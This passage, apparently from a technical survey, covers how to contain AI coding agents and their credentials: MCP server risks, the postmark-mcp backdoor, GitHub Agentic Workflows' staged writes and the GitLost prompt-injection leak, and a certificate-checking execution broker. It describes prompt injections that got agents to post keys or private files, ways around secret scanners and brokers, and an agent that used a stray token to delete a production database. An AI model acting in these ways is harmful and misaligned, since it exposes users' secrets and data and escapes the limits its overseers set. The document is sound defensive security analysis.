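A remote MCP server runs on its operator's machines. It can't read the user's files, but its operator can change the code without the user installing anything, and a server with many users may hold tokens for all of them. During sign-in, a malicious server can also give the client internal web addresses instead of genuine ones. If the client runs on a cloud machine, a request to one of these addresses may reach the service that issues the machine's credentials. The guidance recommends blocking internal addresses and sending sign-in requests through a filtering proxy.

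The client starts a local server as a program on the user's computer and usually exchanges messages with it through standard input and output. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, servers that communicate this way should not follow its authorisation rules and should take credentials from their environment instead. In practice, the credential is often a static key in an environment variable. The specification doesn't limit that key's audience, scope or lifetime.

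A local server also runs with the client's privileges, so its code can read whatever the client can read. Clients that offer one-click installation must show the user the full command and ask for approval, but sandboxing the server is only recommended. Users may therefore get a consent dialog without any containment, and few people can judge a package from the command that starts it.

### What tool processes and sub-agents inherit

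*Ring-0 by Default*, published in October 2026, provides some evidence of how exposed such a key is. Li and colleagues took 116 protection and management mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and looked for the equivalent of each in today's agents. They judged 65 to be missing and only 11 to work in essentially the same way. They based most of these judgements on documentation and analysis, but tested 25 mechanisms on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI.

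Each run used a fresh container with no internet access. In some runs, a script replaced the model and issued tool calls directly, to show what the software around the model would block. In others, gpt-6.1-sol chose the actions. The researchers used this model with all three products and repeated each test involving it five times.

Under Codex CLI, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, one process could read the environment variables of another process run by the same user, including API keys. When asked to read such a secret, the model printed it in all five runs with Codex CLI and in four of five with Claude Code, but masked it every time with Gemini CLI. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the model rather than the product. The model was the same throughout, so the products' prompts or tools presumably influenced its behaviour, but no product enforced a rule against printing the secret.

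The sub-agent test covered file permissions across nine combinations of product and permission mode. In all 45 runs, a sub-agent could write outside the project's folder exactly when its parent could. Sub-agents inherited their parent's full authority instead of a narrower share.

Neither test involved an MCP server's key. But a local MCP server is an ordinary process, so the first result should apply to it unless a container or a separate user account isolates it. Five runs are too few to estimate how often a model will print a secret, though this matters less than the fact that any process running under the account can read the secret.

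If a broker places the chat token in the local adapter's environment, an agent with a command line under the same account can read it, and so can every other local MCP server. The broker could then report that the agent holds no credentials even though the agent has access to the token. The ticket reader could also take the poster's key, however much the orchestrator had narrowed the reader's own grant.

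### The postmark-mcp package

In September 2025, the security company Koi discovered that an MCP server was secretly sending copies of emails to an outside address, an attack that had little to do with tokens. The server, postmark-mcp, was a package on npm, the main public repository for JavaScript software. It let agents send email through Postmark, an email service for applications. Postmark had nothing to do with the package and had not published its own MCP server on npm. According to Koi, the developer copied code from Postmark's genuine project and later added a line that copied the emails. The Hacker News (2025) reported that researchers described postmark-mcp as the first malicious MCP server found in the wild.

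ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) records that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released the first malicious version, 1.0.16, two days later. A tool could be legitimate for months before it turns malicious, as Koi warns, but this one had been available for only two days.

Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* prints the full code of version 1.0.18, which shows how the attack worked:

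1. The client starts the server locally, and the server reads its Postmark token from an environment variable.
2. The agent calls the "sendEmail" tool with a recipient, a subject and a body. The tool has no argument for a blind copy.
3. The server builds a normal Postmark request and adds a fixed blind-copy address.
4. Postmark accepts the token and delivers the message to both addresses.
5. The server reports success to the agent, listing the message number, the recipient and the subject, but not the second address.

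At least in this version, a second tool that sends email from a template doesn't add the copy, although Koi describes the theft as affecting every email.

The scale of the theft is uncertain, and nobody has published a count of the stolen emails. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week and assumed that 20% were in active use. From this it estimated that about 300 organisations were affected and 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen a day, figures it presents as guesses. The estimate treats each active download as a separate organisation, although one developer or automated system can download a package many times. Paubox gives 1,643 downloads in total, which fits a package that was available for less than two weeks.

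The attack would have passed every token rule in the MCP specification. The Postmark token was genuine, it went to Postmark, and the server used it to send an email that the agent had asked for. Most of the credential designs in the earlier sections would not have stopped it either. Hartman's 60-second token lasts long enough to send one message with a hidden recipient. An adapter that held the key for a sender-constrained token would have signed the altered request. A vault proxy that checked only the destination would have attached the real token to it.

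### Testing four defences against the hidden copy

Pinning the package at version 1.0.15 or earlier would have protected its users. Anyone who first installed it after 17 September and pinned the latest version would have pinned the malicious code. PyPI's suggested three-day wait would have ended on 20 September. The package had disappeared from npm by 25 September, and *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), its entry in OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages, appeared the next day, so a longer wait might have worked.

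Pinning is more useful when someone reads the changes before upgrading. Snyk found only two notable new lines between 1.0.15 and 1.0.18, one of which contained the outside email address, so a reviewer would probably have noticed it. Checking Postmark's own documentation might have been even quicker, since the company had never offered the package. Users of a remote server can't pin its code.

Isolation would not have stopped the copies. The malicious line needed only the email and a way to send it, and a container must include both even if it has no access to the user's other files. But isolation would have limited an attacker who also searched the machine for keys. Running each local server under its own user account also helps protect that server's token from the agent and from other adapters.

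Limiting outbound connections would not have stopped the copying, because the server never contacted the attacker's machine. It sent one request to Postmark, which any sensible list of permitted hosts would have included, and Postmark's mail system delivered the copy. Snyk recommended blocking the attacker's domain on the company's network, which was a reasonable precaution but wouldn't have stopped these copies, because they left from Postmark's network. A strict list of permitted hosts would also have broken a legitimate feature, since the tool downloads attachments from whatever web addresses the agent supplies.

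Such limits are still worth having, because a slightly different version could have sent the text directly to the attacker. They need to cover whole processes. Li and colleagues found that the built-in web tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked which host they were contacting, but a shell command reached an internal host in all three products they tested.

Checks on tool descriptions would have found nothing, because the malicious line was in the code and the description, arguments and reply looked normal. Snyk acknowledges that the attack used a code backdoor rather than poisoned instructions, but still recommends its own scanner, MCP-Scan, as a precaution.

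These checks are better suited to the altered ticket tool described earlier. A client could store the description that a person approved and ask for approval again if it changes. Li and colleagues list a check of this kind among the protections that agents still need. It would catch a later change, but not instructions already present at the first approval, or a server that does something other than what its description says.

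### Checking what the adapter sends

A fifth defence fits the postmark-mcp case better than these four. A proxy between the adapter and Postmark could hold the token and compare each outgoing request with the call that the kernel approved. If the agent asked for one recipient and the request contained two, the proxy would reject it. A gateway between the agent and its adapters, such as the one in GitHub Agentic Workflows, would miss the extra recipient because the adapter adds it after the call has passed through the gateway.

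The proxy must understand Postmark's request format and have a copy of the approved call that the adapter can't change. It must also compare every field that matters. If it checked only the "to" line, the blind copy would still get through. The adapter must have no token of its own, or it could bypass the proxy.

If its outbound traffic were also limited, the adapter could no longer send the message directly to the attacker's server. It would still write the reply that the agent reads, so it could report an email as sent after discarding it.

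## GitHub Agentic Workflows: an agent assumed to be compromised

In GitHub Agentic Workflows, the agent records the changes it wants, and a separate job makes them after the agent has stopped. By contrast, a proxy that compares outgoing requests with approved calls has to do so while the agent and its adapters are still running.

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs coding agents such as Claude, Codex and Copilot inside GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automating work on code repositories. A maintainer describes a task in a Markdown file, for example "correct the documentation when somebody reports an error", and a compiler turns the file into an Actions workflow. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* that GitHub moved the product out of public preview on 28 October 2026.

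### What GitHub expects the agent to do

GitHub's *Under the hood*, an engineering post from March 2026, assumes that an agent will try to read and write state it shouldn't, communicate over unintended channels and abuse legitimate ones. The documentation agent might look for another tool's key, then send it to an attacker's server or hide it in a comment it has permission to post.

GitHub's *Security Architecture* goes further and assumes the attacker can take over a whole container and run any code in it. It excludes hardware attacks, cryptographic attacks, side channels, and covert channels, which carry information by means not intended for communication. Excluding covert channels is hard to reconcile with the aim of containing abuse of legitimate channels, because an agent could encode a secret in the wording of an ordinary comment.

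These assumptions matter because all the components of an ordinary Actions job share one trust domain on a virtual machine. Keys for the model and for MCP servers are stored in environment variables and configuration files that every process on the machine can see. This is convenient for a fixed script, which does the same thing each time. But an agent with a command line can search those files, the workflow logs and the records that Linux keeps about running processes, then publish what it finds in an issue.

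Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* describes how Aonan Guan and researchers from Johns Hopkins University used attacks of this kind against three other agents that run on Actions. A malicious title on a pull request, which is a proposed set of code changes, made Anthropic's review agent post its API key and GitHub token as "findings" in a comment. GitHub's own Copilot agent removed sensitive variables from the commands it ran, but a command could still read them from the parent process. Encoding the keys got them past a secret scanner, and an ordinary Git push sent them through the firewall. The researchers did not test Agentic Workflows, but their attacks show that filters do little to protect a key when no boundary separates it from an agent on the same machine.

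### Three layers of containment

GitHub divides its defences into three layers. The substrate is the machine and its containers, the configuration determines what runs in them and with which tokens, and the plan determines what happens and in what order.

| Layer | What it enforces | What it trusts | What survives a failure above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | stages with separate permissions, and checks on the data passed between them | the compiler's plan and the code that filters the agent's requests | if the agent is hijacked, only changes that pass the checks take effect |
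| Configuration | which components start, how they connect and which tokens each receives | the maintainer's settings and the tools that interpret them | if a check is missing, the agent still has no write token, and the write job is limited by its own |
| Substrate | separate memory, and network paths that run through a firewall | the hardware, kernel, container software, firewall, API proxy and MCP gateway | if a setting is too generous, containers still cannot read each other's memory |

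A sound plan can't make up for a broken kernel. Strict isolation also can't correct a misplaced token. If a maintainer gives the agent's container a write token, the substrate will keep other containers away from the token, but the agent can use it freely.

The compiler is in the trusted base of both upper layers. It checks the maintainer's file, pins the workflow's Actions components to exact versions, and generates the jobs and their permissions. In strict mode, which is the default, it rejects wildcard network domains and write permissions for the agent. An error in the compiler could therefore remove a boundary from every workflow it compiles.

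### Where the credentials sit

The agent runs in its own container, and its web traffic must pass through a firewall that allows only listed domains. Two separate, trusted containers hold the credentials the agent needs. An API proxy adds the model key to requests for the model. The MCP gateway starts each MCP server in its own container and gives it the credential it needs.

| Credential | Where it sits | What a hijacked agent can do with it |
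|---|---|---|
| Model key | API proxy | send requests to the model, but not read the key |
| Tool credentials | MCP gateway and the relevant server's container | call the permitted tools |
| GitHub token for reading | GitHub's MCP server | read whatever the token and gateway allow |
| Repository write permission | a job that starts after the agent exits | leave requests for that job |

The API proxy protects the secret, but GitHub warns against relying on it to check which program in the agent's container is calling. Malicious code that the agent downloads can therefore use the proxy too and run up a model bill. The separate server containers limit what a malicious adapter can steal, but the adapter can still return false replies.

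GitHub says it aims to give the agent no secrets. Its *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft dated 1 October, sets a slightly weaker minimum. It forbids giving the agent access to write credentials but allows a read token, which can still expose private code if stolen.

Coding agents also need compilers and other programs installed on the host machine. In the March design, the agent can read the host's file system but not write to it, and empty folders hide selected paths. *Security Architecture* instead describes exposing some system directories as read-only and the user's home and temporary directories as writable. In both designs, the agent is kept from secrets only if nobody has left one in a path it can see. With an old write key from such a path, the agent could bypass the staging process, as it could bypass Hartman's broker.

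The specification is also inconsistent about the safe outputs server, the small MCP server that records the agent's requests. In the architecture diagram, this server has no access to GitHub's API, but in a later discussion of threats it holds the GitHub token and pushes commits. The threat discussed there is an agent planting a folder with a false Git configuration so that the server works on the wrong repository. If that token had write permission, an attacker who took over the server would gain write access while the agent was still running, which the specification's first security requirement is meant to prevent. The push may take place in the later job, but the draft should state this clearly.

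### One pull request from declaration to creation

Suppose someone reports a wrong command in a project's installation guide, and the documentation workflow may open one pull request per run:

1. Before the agent starts, the workflow checks the role and permissions of whoever triggered it. It also cleans the report by converting HTML tags to plain text, disabling mentions of other users and removing links to untrusted sites.
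2. The agent reads the repository, corrects the guide in its own working copy and calls a tool named "create_pull_request" with a title and description.
3. The safe outputs server checks that the call has the right fields, adds it as a line in a file and replies "success". Nothing has changed on GitHub yet.
4. The agent exits. Its job uploads the file of requests and the proposed code changes to GitHub's artifact storage.
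5. A separate job asks another model to look for leaked secrets and malicious code. If it objects, the workflow stops.
6. The write job downloads the requests and applies the fixed checks.
7. If they pass, the job pushes the changes to a new branch and opens a draft pull request, with a footer that links to the run that produced it.

A person can then read the draft and decide whether to merge it. GitHub also offers a preview mode, in which the write job lists what it would have done and changes nothing.

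The write job needs permission to change repository contents and create pull requests. By default it can also create issues, because it opens one if the pull request fails. This is more authority than the task needs, since permission to change contents covers more than the new branch. The job's code has to limit its changes to that branch, and protection rules on the main branch provide a second barrier.

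Staging also has a practical drawback. The agent exits before the pull request is created, so it can't see whether the project's tests pass and correct its mistake if they don't. It also can't find out the number of an issue it has asked for, so it uses a temporary placeholder that the write job later replaces.

### What the specification requires

The draft specification requires the agent to run without write permission and with no route to the write job's credentials. The agent's requests must travel through artifact storage, not through a shared folder, an environment variable or a network connection. Each write job must have only the permissions its operations need. The draft recommends a separate job for each type of operation but doesn't require one, so a single job can hold the combined permissions of several types.

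Within the write job, the checks must run in this order:

1. The request has the correct fields.
2. The number of requests of each type is within the limit.
3. The job cleans the text, for example by removing dangerous links and disabling commands.
4. If the maintainer has listed permitted web domains, the job removes links to all others.
5. If the request names another repository, that repository must be on an approved list.
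6. Any references to other items must resolve to real ones.
7. Only then may the job call GitHub's API.

A failure at any of the first six steps must prevent the call. In the first step, the write job rechecks the fields that the safe outputs server has already checked. It can't rely on the server's check, because the agent might be able to add a line to the file of requests without using the server. The specification elsewhere refers to this file as "agent-controlled", and in at least one configuration it sits in a directory where the agent can write.

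If the workflow allows three pull requests and the agent declares four, the job must reject all four, because creating only some of them could leave the repository in an inconsistent state. This strict count limit prevents a flood of pull requests, but an attacker can easily exploit it to block the agent's legitimate ones by injecting an instruction to open one extra.

For pull requests, the job cleans up the branch name and normally adds a random suffix, so the agent can't overwrite an existing branch by choosing its name. Maintainers can also restrict which files a pull request may change. The text rules cover only the title and description, because removing suspicious patterns from source code would break legitimate programs.

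A similar rule protects memory that lasts between runs. GitHub gives each run one of four integrity levels, based on how trusted its inputs are under the workflow's policy, and each level has its own branch for saved data. A run can read data from a higher level but not from a lower one. A stranger may use an issue to get an agent to save a false "team preference", but a run that accepts only approved material won't load it.

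### Fixed rules and the second model

If the limit is one pull request and the checking code is correct, the write job will never open two in the same run, whatever the agent read or wrote. A tester can examine the code, and the claim covers even inputs nobody has thought of. This is the kind of check Anderson had in mind.

The model that reviews the artifacts can't support a claim like this. By default it uses the same AI engine as the agent, with a different prompt, so text that misleads one may well mislead the other. It also has to read a description and code written by the hijacked agent, which can contain instructions aimed at the reviewer. *Security Architecture* gives no detection rate, but if, for illustration, the reviewer caught 95% of attacks and each attempt were independent, an attacker who opened 20 differently worded issues would have a roughly 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting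 at least one past it.

The reviewer is still worth having because GitHub gave it no write permission. It can only pass or block a request, and the fixed checks apply even to requests it passes. If an attacker fools the reviewer, the workflow is no less safe than it would be without one, although a reviewer that blocks too readily could stop useful work.

A fixed rule guarantees only what it specifies. GitHub's credential scan looks for known secrets and familiar patterns, and the specification rates pattern detection as "medium" because new formats evade it. A rule that removes strings matching a pattern can work perfectly and still let a secret through. In the Copilot test, Guan's keys got past a scanner because they were encoded.

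### A harmful change inside a permitted pull request

A poisoned report might lead the agent to correct the guide and also replace a download link in the installation script. Every fixed check could pass, because the agent opened only the one pull request it was permitted to open and the script wasn't on the list of protected files.

GitHub acknowledges that an agent can produce plausible but inappropriate content while staying within its limits. For code, the main safeguard is the person who reviews the draft, who has to find one bad line in a mostly correct change, perhaps after reviewing several others like it. A maintainer can remove this safeguard, since the specification includes an operation that merges pull requests. If a workflow allows both creation and merging, staging still records and counts the changes, but they may take effect without a human reading them.

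### GitLost and the disclosure of private data

In July 2026 the security company Noma published GitLost, an attack on Agentic Workflows that didn't need to break any of the write rules. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) explains that the workflow started when somebody assigned an issue. The workflow then read the issue's title and body and posted a comment in reply. It also had read access to the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

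The attacker needed only to open an issue in the public repository and wait. According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, Noma disguised its issue as a request from a vice-president of sales and included a question about the README file in a private repository. The agent fetched the file and posted its contents in a public comment. GitHub's guardrails had stopped earlier attempts but failed once Noma added the word "Additionally".

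The failed safeguard seems to have depended on the model's judgement, since a single word made the difference. Cleaning the input wouldn't have helped much, because the request was ordinary English with no suspicious tags or links. The workflow also allowed the output, which was one comment in a permitted place. GitLost is a real example of the weakness that Tran-Truong and colleagues proved for monitors that ignore content.

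Accounts of the attack differ on where the fault lay. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* presents it as a flaw in the product, while Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) attributes it to the workflow's settings. Both are partly right. The attack required someone to give an agent that answers strangers access to private code, which is a serious mistake. But the threat model assumes that an agent will abuse legitimate channels, so a design that follows it should make this combination hard to set up by accident. Noma proposed a warning in the documentation about sharing keys between repositories. The Next Web reported in July that GitHub had not added it and had not replied to The Register's questions.

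GitHub had already announced in March that it would add controls based on whether a repository is public or private. The October specification includes a default policy that restricts the flow of private data to public places, and strict mode rejects attempts to turn it off. But the default applies to "private workflows", and Noma's attack began in a public repository, so it isn't clear that this policy alone would have stopped it.

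Narrowing the agent's read permission is the more dependable remedy. GitHub lets maintainers set a policy at the MCP gateway that limits the agent to public repositories or to a named list. With either setting, the gateway would have refused the request for the private README before its contents reached the model. This protects the data only if the agent can't reach the repository another way, for example with its own read token.

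### Mistakes in the configuration

Strict mode catches some dangerous settings, but a maintainer can still bypass the protections. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) points out that they don't cover direct write permissions or custom jobs. If a custom job has a deployment key and runs a script the agent wrote, the agent effectively has the key's authority, even though no write token entered its container.

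Other settings weaken the checks without bypassing them. A maintainer can remove the count limit, which should trigger a compiler warning. The list of domains permitted in outgoing text is empty by default, so domains are not filtered unless a maintainer adds some.

The specification contains conflicting rules for an empty list of permitted repositories. One part requires the write job to reject every change to another repository. Under the entry for the setting, an empty list imposes no restriction and the job should proceed. The first rule is safe, but a programmer who followed the second could build a job that lets an agent write to any repository the token can access. Maintainers can avoid the problem by naming the permitted repositories and limiting the token to them.

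The compiler also calculates a hash of the configuration, and the workflow checks it before running. This catches changes made to the settings without recompiling. An attacker who controls the repository can still change the settings and recompile the workflow, so code review of workflow files is also part of the trusted base.

### Dependence on the runner

Everything in the agent's job depends on the virtual machine and its container software. A kernel flaw that let the agent escape its container could expose the model key and the tool credentials, which are on the same machine. The MCP gateway is also a valuable target because it starts containers through Docker's control socket, and a program that controls this socket can usually start a container with access to the whole host.

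The separate write job limits the damage even then. An escaped agent could forge the file of requests, tamper with local logs and steal the credentials used for reading, but the write token would not yet be on the machine. The agent would still have to get its forged requests past the checks in the next job. This protection holds if that job starts on a clean machine. On a company's own runner that keeps files or processes between jobs, the escaped agent could wait for the write token to arrive.

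GitHub records traffic at the firewall, model requests at the API proxy and tool calls at the gateway, which should help an investigator reconstruct an attack. The records are less reliable after an escape, unless the workflow has already copied them elsewhere.

The evidence that the containers keep the keys from the agent comes from GitHub itself, in the published design and a conformance script that confirms, among other things, that the agent's job has no write permissions. Noma showed that the agent could disclose data it had permission to read, but didn't report stealing a key or escaping from a container. Guan's team did steal keys, but from agents with a different design.

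## Sovereign Execution Broker: cloud resources that accept changes only from a broker

GitHub's staged writes control one workflow, but the repository still accepts changes from any other program with a valid write token. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, June 2026) puts the restriction on the resource instead. A company configures its cloud accounts to refuse any change to production that doesn't come from one broker. The broker makes a change only when it receives a signed certificate approving that exact change.

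The broker is the last stage of a larger system that grew out of *OpenKedge* (2026), a framework that replaced static API keys with signed contracts for individual changes. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026) describes the stage before the broker, an admission service that evaluates each proposal and issues the certificates.

### What the design trusts

He and Yu assume that the components in this table work correctly. The right-hand column follows from how the broker uses each one.

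| Trusted component | What an attacker who controlled it could do |
|---|---|
| Broker's execution environment | make any change the broker's role permits, without a certificate |
| Admission service's signing key | forge certificates |
| Broker's signing key | forge entries in the log |
| Revocation service | keep withdrawn certificates alive, or block every change |
| Cloud identity provider | issue sessions wider than the broker requested |
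| Target's access control | accept changes that bypass the broker |
| Log | erase the record that somebody has used a certificate, so that it works twice |

An attacker who has compromised the broker needs no certificate, because AWS, the cloud platform in the main example, recognises the broker's identity and does not check the certificate's signature.

He and Yu do not trust the agent runtime or any single validator, which may be compromised or biased. They also distrust local administrators, who might attempt a malicious emergency override. Protection against administrators is limited, however, because one who can edit the cloud's permission rules can allow a caller other than the broker to make changes.

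### A firewall change from proposal to log

In He and Yu's example, an operations agent wants to open port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic, to a range of internal addresses:

1. The agent submits its proposal. A compiler turns it into a contract that states the operation, the firewall group, the port, the addresses and the level of risk.
2. The admission service gathers evidence, such as the current firewall settings and an incident ticket, and scores the risk. He and Yu rate firewall changes as high-stakes, so this one needs a quorum of automated validators and human signatures.
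3. If they approve, the admission service signs a certificate.
4. The agent's software sends the certificate and the request to the broker, which runs its checks and marks the certificate as used.
5. The broker obtains a temporary AWS session that can only add inbound rules to that firewall group.
6. AWS's permission rules may be unable to limit the session to port 443, so the broker's own proxy compares the port and addresses with the contract before forwarding the call.
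7. The broker signs a record of the result, including a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the firewall's new state when it can obtain one, and writes it to the log.

If a check fails before the call, the broker signs a record of the refusal instead. The proxy in step 6 prevents an agent from using its approval for a different target, which is possible under Hartman's minting model.

The temporary session lasts 15 minutes, the shortest AWS allows. An attacker who copied it could open a different port on the same firewall group during that time, unless AWS also required the call to arrive through the proxy's network.

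The broker also works with Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, where He and Yu report using 60-second tokens. This is hard to reconcile with Kubernetes' *Projected Volumes*, which gives a minimum of 600 seconds for the type of token they name. *KEP-1205* (2019), the design document for these tokens, warns that the issuer may return a different lifetime from the one requested, so the real tokens may last ten times as long as reported.

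### What the certificate binds

The broker goes ahead only if eight conditions all hold:

V = Φ_sig ∧ Φ_match ∧ Φ_time ∧ Φ_policy ∧ Φ_rev ∧ Φ_drift ∧ Φ_replay ∧ Scopeable

- Φ_sig: the admission service's signature is genuine.
- Φ_match: the operation, target and parameters in the request fit the contract inside the certificate.
- Φ_time: the certificate has not expired.
- Φ_policy: the policy version in the certificate is still in force.
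- Φ_rev: nobody has revoked the certificate.
- Φ_drift: the target has not changed too much since approval.
- Φ_replay: nobody has used the certificate's nonce, a single-use value, before.
- Scopeable: the platform or the broker's proxy can enforce every restriction in the contract.

An agent therefore can't use a certificate issued for restarting a service to delete a database, or use one certificate to open the port twice.

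The certificate doesn't name the agent. The request identifies its caller, but the published matching rule doesn't compare that identity with anything. An attacker who copied an unused certificate could probably use it, but only to make the approved change once before the certificate expired, which is far less than a stolen key would allow.

The two papers' certificate formats are not fully compatible. The broker needs a nonce, but the admission paper's certificate has none. The broker also needs the evidence itself to measure how far the target has drifted, but the certificate includes only a hash of it, which can show that something changed but not by how much. Anyone building both parts would have to reconcile the formats first.

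### When an approval goes out of date

A revocation epoch is a counter that the whole system shares. Each certificate carries the counter's value at the time of signing, and the broker rejects the certificate if the value has since changed. During an incident, the security team can advance the counter from 7 to 8 to invalidate every unused certificate marked 7, without having to list them one by one.

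The drawback is that a harmless scaling change loses its approval along with the dangerous firewall change. He and Yu describe narrower measures for the admission service, such as suspending one region or one type of action, but the broker's published check compares only the one counter.

Each copy of the broker fetches the counter every five seconds. In testing, the delay between advancing the counter and full rejection averaged 2.6 seconds and was at most 5.2. The broker checks the counter before it mints a session, so a revocation doesn't cancel an existing session, even if someone has copied it.

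The firewall itself may also change between approval and execution. The broker reads its live state S and compares it with the evidence E from the time of approval:

Distance(Project(E), Project(S)) ≤ ε

"Project" keeps only the settings that matter to this contract, and ε is the permitted difference. With ε set to zero, even an edited description caused a rejection, and the broker rejected 4.2% of changes in a simulated workload. A higher tolerance would interrupt less work, but somebody would have to decide which differences are harmless for each type of change. There is still a short delay between reading the state and changing it. Designs that check the state at the moment a change takes effect try to close this gap. Cloud services can also return slightly outdated information.

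If the broker can't reach the revocation service, it relies on its last copy of the counter for up to five seconds and then refuses every request. For riskier changes it also refuses if the target can't report its live state. If the broker crashes after marking a certificate as used, the certificate stays used unless the broker can prove that no change took place. These rules are safe against an attacker who cuts the broker off from the network, but they could also block the repair that would end an outage.

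### Three assumptions about the deployment

He and Yu claim that a hijacked agent can't change production without a valid certificate for that change. Their proof considers five ways an agent might succeed and shows that each leads to a contradiction. If the agent bypasses the broker, the contradiction follows directly from the assumption that the cloud refuses the call. The proof is sound given its assumptions, but whoever configures the cloud accounts must still make the cloud refuse such calls, which is the hardest part.

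The Sovereign Execution Broker design assumes that no agent runtime holds standing credentials that can change production. In practice, this has to cover any credential the agent can find. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* describes how a coding agent at PocketOS ran into a credential problem, found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the production database and its backups. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave full access to the company's account on the hosting platform, Railway. The founder later confirmed that the data had been recovered, although Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reported that some recent data could not be fully restored. A broker would not have prevented the deletion as long as Railway accepted that token from anyone who had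 it.

He and Yu also assume that targets accept changes only from the broker's role and the sessions it issues. On AWS, a company would enforce this with service control policies, central rules that limit what users and roles in its accounts may do. In Kubernetes, agents' accounts would lack permission to change protected resources, and a separate check would reject any change without a certificate number and nonce that match the broker's log.

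One forgotten administrator key is enough to break this assumption. Suppose an administrator put a key on a build server for an urgent repair, exempted it from the central rule and never removed it. The agent doesn't hold the key, but it can submit a script that the build server runs. The script uses the key to open the remote login port to the internet, and AWS accepts the change. The agent has changed production without a certificate, a broker check or an entry in the broker's log.

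Some exemptions exist by default. AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* explains that the rules don't apply to users and roles in the management account (which controls the other accounts), the special roles that AWS services use, or outsiders whom a resource's own policy lets in. A forgotten key in the management account therefore needs no added exemption to bypass the broker. If a company has shared a storage bucket with a contractor, the contractor's programs can keep changing it without the broker.

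The remaining assumption is that the agent has no way to use emergency accounts. If an agent could read an emergency credential, it could make any change the account permits. Even without the credential, it might persuade an operator to use the account on its behalf, which is plausible during an outage when the agent is the one reporting what has gone wrong.

He and Yu suggest that an operator sign an override, which the broker checks against a separate emergency policy. This doesn't work if the broker has failed. An account that works without the broker would need an exemption, so the targets would no longer accept changes only from the broker. He and Yu take a stricter position in their admission paper, arguing that emergency changes should also go through admission, with narrow permissions and short-lived certificates, because a bypass loses the evidence needed to hold anyone accountable.

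### What the tests covered

He and Yu built the broker in about 4,200 lines of Go and ran three copies on AWS. They measured its speed using live AWS and Kubernetes services, running 5,000 trials per configuration, one request at a time.

| Measurement | Kubernetes update | AWS firewall change |
|---|---|---|
| Delay added by the broker, median | 28.2 ms | 136.9 ms |
| Delay added by the broker, 99th percentile | 47.1 ms | 284.1 ms |
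| Part spent reading live state | 12.1 ms | 85.3 ms |
| Part spent obtaining a temporary credential | 12.1 ms | 46.7 ms |
| Direct call without the broker, median | 12.5 ms | 85.0 ms |
| Estimated total time for the client, median | 40.7 ms | 221.9 ms |

The total times are estimates, made by adding the broker's delay to the time for a direct call. The paper's conclusion gives the AWS delay as 195 milliseconds, and one passage gives 105.2 milliseconds for obtaining the AWS credential. The two discrepancies probably have the same cause, because replacing 46.7 with 105.2 raises the delay to 195.4 milliseconds. Either delay is acceptable for a firewall change that may have waited several minutes for a human signature.

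Under heavier load, the broker peaked at 820 Kubernetes requests a second and 240 AWS requests a second. Above that, AWS began refusing to issue sessions.

The security tests covered nine scenarios, with 1,000 cases of each:

- a request with no valid certificate
- a request that doesn't match its certificate
- a reused certificate
- an outdated policy version
- an outdated revocation epoch
- a lost connection to the revocation service
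- a malformed certificate
- a target that has changed since approval
- a forbidden parameter, such as the wrong port

The broker rejected all 9,000. Each scenario tests a fixed rule, so later cases add little to the first. He and Yu also simulated 50 crashes, 25 before the call to the cloud and 25 during or just after it. The crashes before the call changed nothing, and the broker correctly recorded the outcome of the others without repeating a change. He and Yu also simulated the lost connections and database failures in these experiments.

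None of the nine scenarios includes a direct call to the cloud that bypasses the broker, which is the attack the design exists to stop. A simple test would be to try opening the port with the agent's own cloud role, a developer's account and an old key in turn, and to check that AWS rejects all three attempts.

The broker also doesn't check whether an approved change is wise. He and Yu tested the admission service separately, on one workstation with simulated targets. They ran 500 proposed changes, labelled by three experts, through it five times each. It admitted unsafe changes at a rate of 0.4%, or ten cases if the rate covers all 2,500 attempts. The broker would have carried out any of these whose certificates passed its checks.

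### Checkable refusal and its costs

The main advantage of refusal at the resource is that a company can check it without relying on the agent. When a monitor sits beside the agent, the company must find every tool, network route and old key the agent might use to prove that the monitor checks every action, as Anderson required. Hartman's network-level controls reduce that work but still depend on covering every route. If the resource refuses every caller except the broker, the company can inspect the resource's permission rules and then try to bypass them. AWS recommends testing such rules on a few accounts first, and the company can use AWS logs to see which programs still call a service.

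This protection lasts only while the configuration stays in place. *OpenKedge* describes safety as "a guaranteed physical property of execution", which is too strong a claim for rules that an administrator can edit. The company would need to repeat its checks whenever it adds an account, a role or an exemption.

It also needs full control of its account permissions. The rules must block direct changes from developers' computers and ordinary service accounts as well as agents, so every existing deployment script must go through the broker or be exempted. He and Yu acknowledge that moving older systems over is complex and that a broker outage stops every agent from making changes.

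The trusted base is also larger, since it includes the admission service, the revocation service, the log, the proxy and the cloud's permission rules, as well as the broker. Only the broker can take on the powerful roles that change production, so a compromised or faulty broker could affect everything those roles can reach. For a company whose agents currently hold broad keys, this is probably still a worthwhile tradeoff, as it was with Hartman's broker.

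The approach suits cloud infrastructure much better than a team's chat channel. People post to the channel directly, so the chat service can't refuse everyone except the broker. A proxy could hold the agent's chat key, but the chat service would still accept any other key the agent found. According to He and Yu, the approach is also unsuitable for very fast control loops, such as processor scheduling, because the checks take too long.

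The guarantee covers changes but not reads. On AWS, agents keep read-only access to gather evidence for their proposals. A hijacked agent could use it to read firewall settings or logs and disclose them through any outgoing channel it has, without sending the broker a request.

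## Permissions that change while a task is running: three research designs

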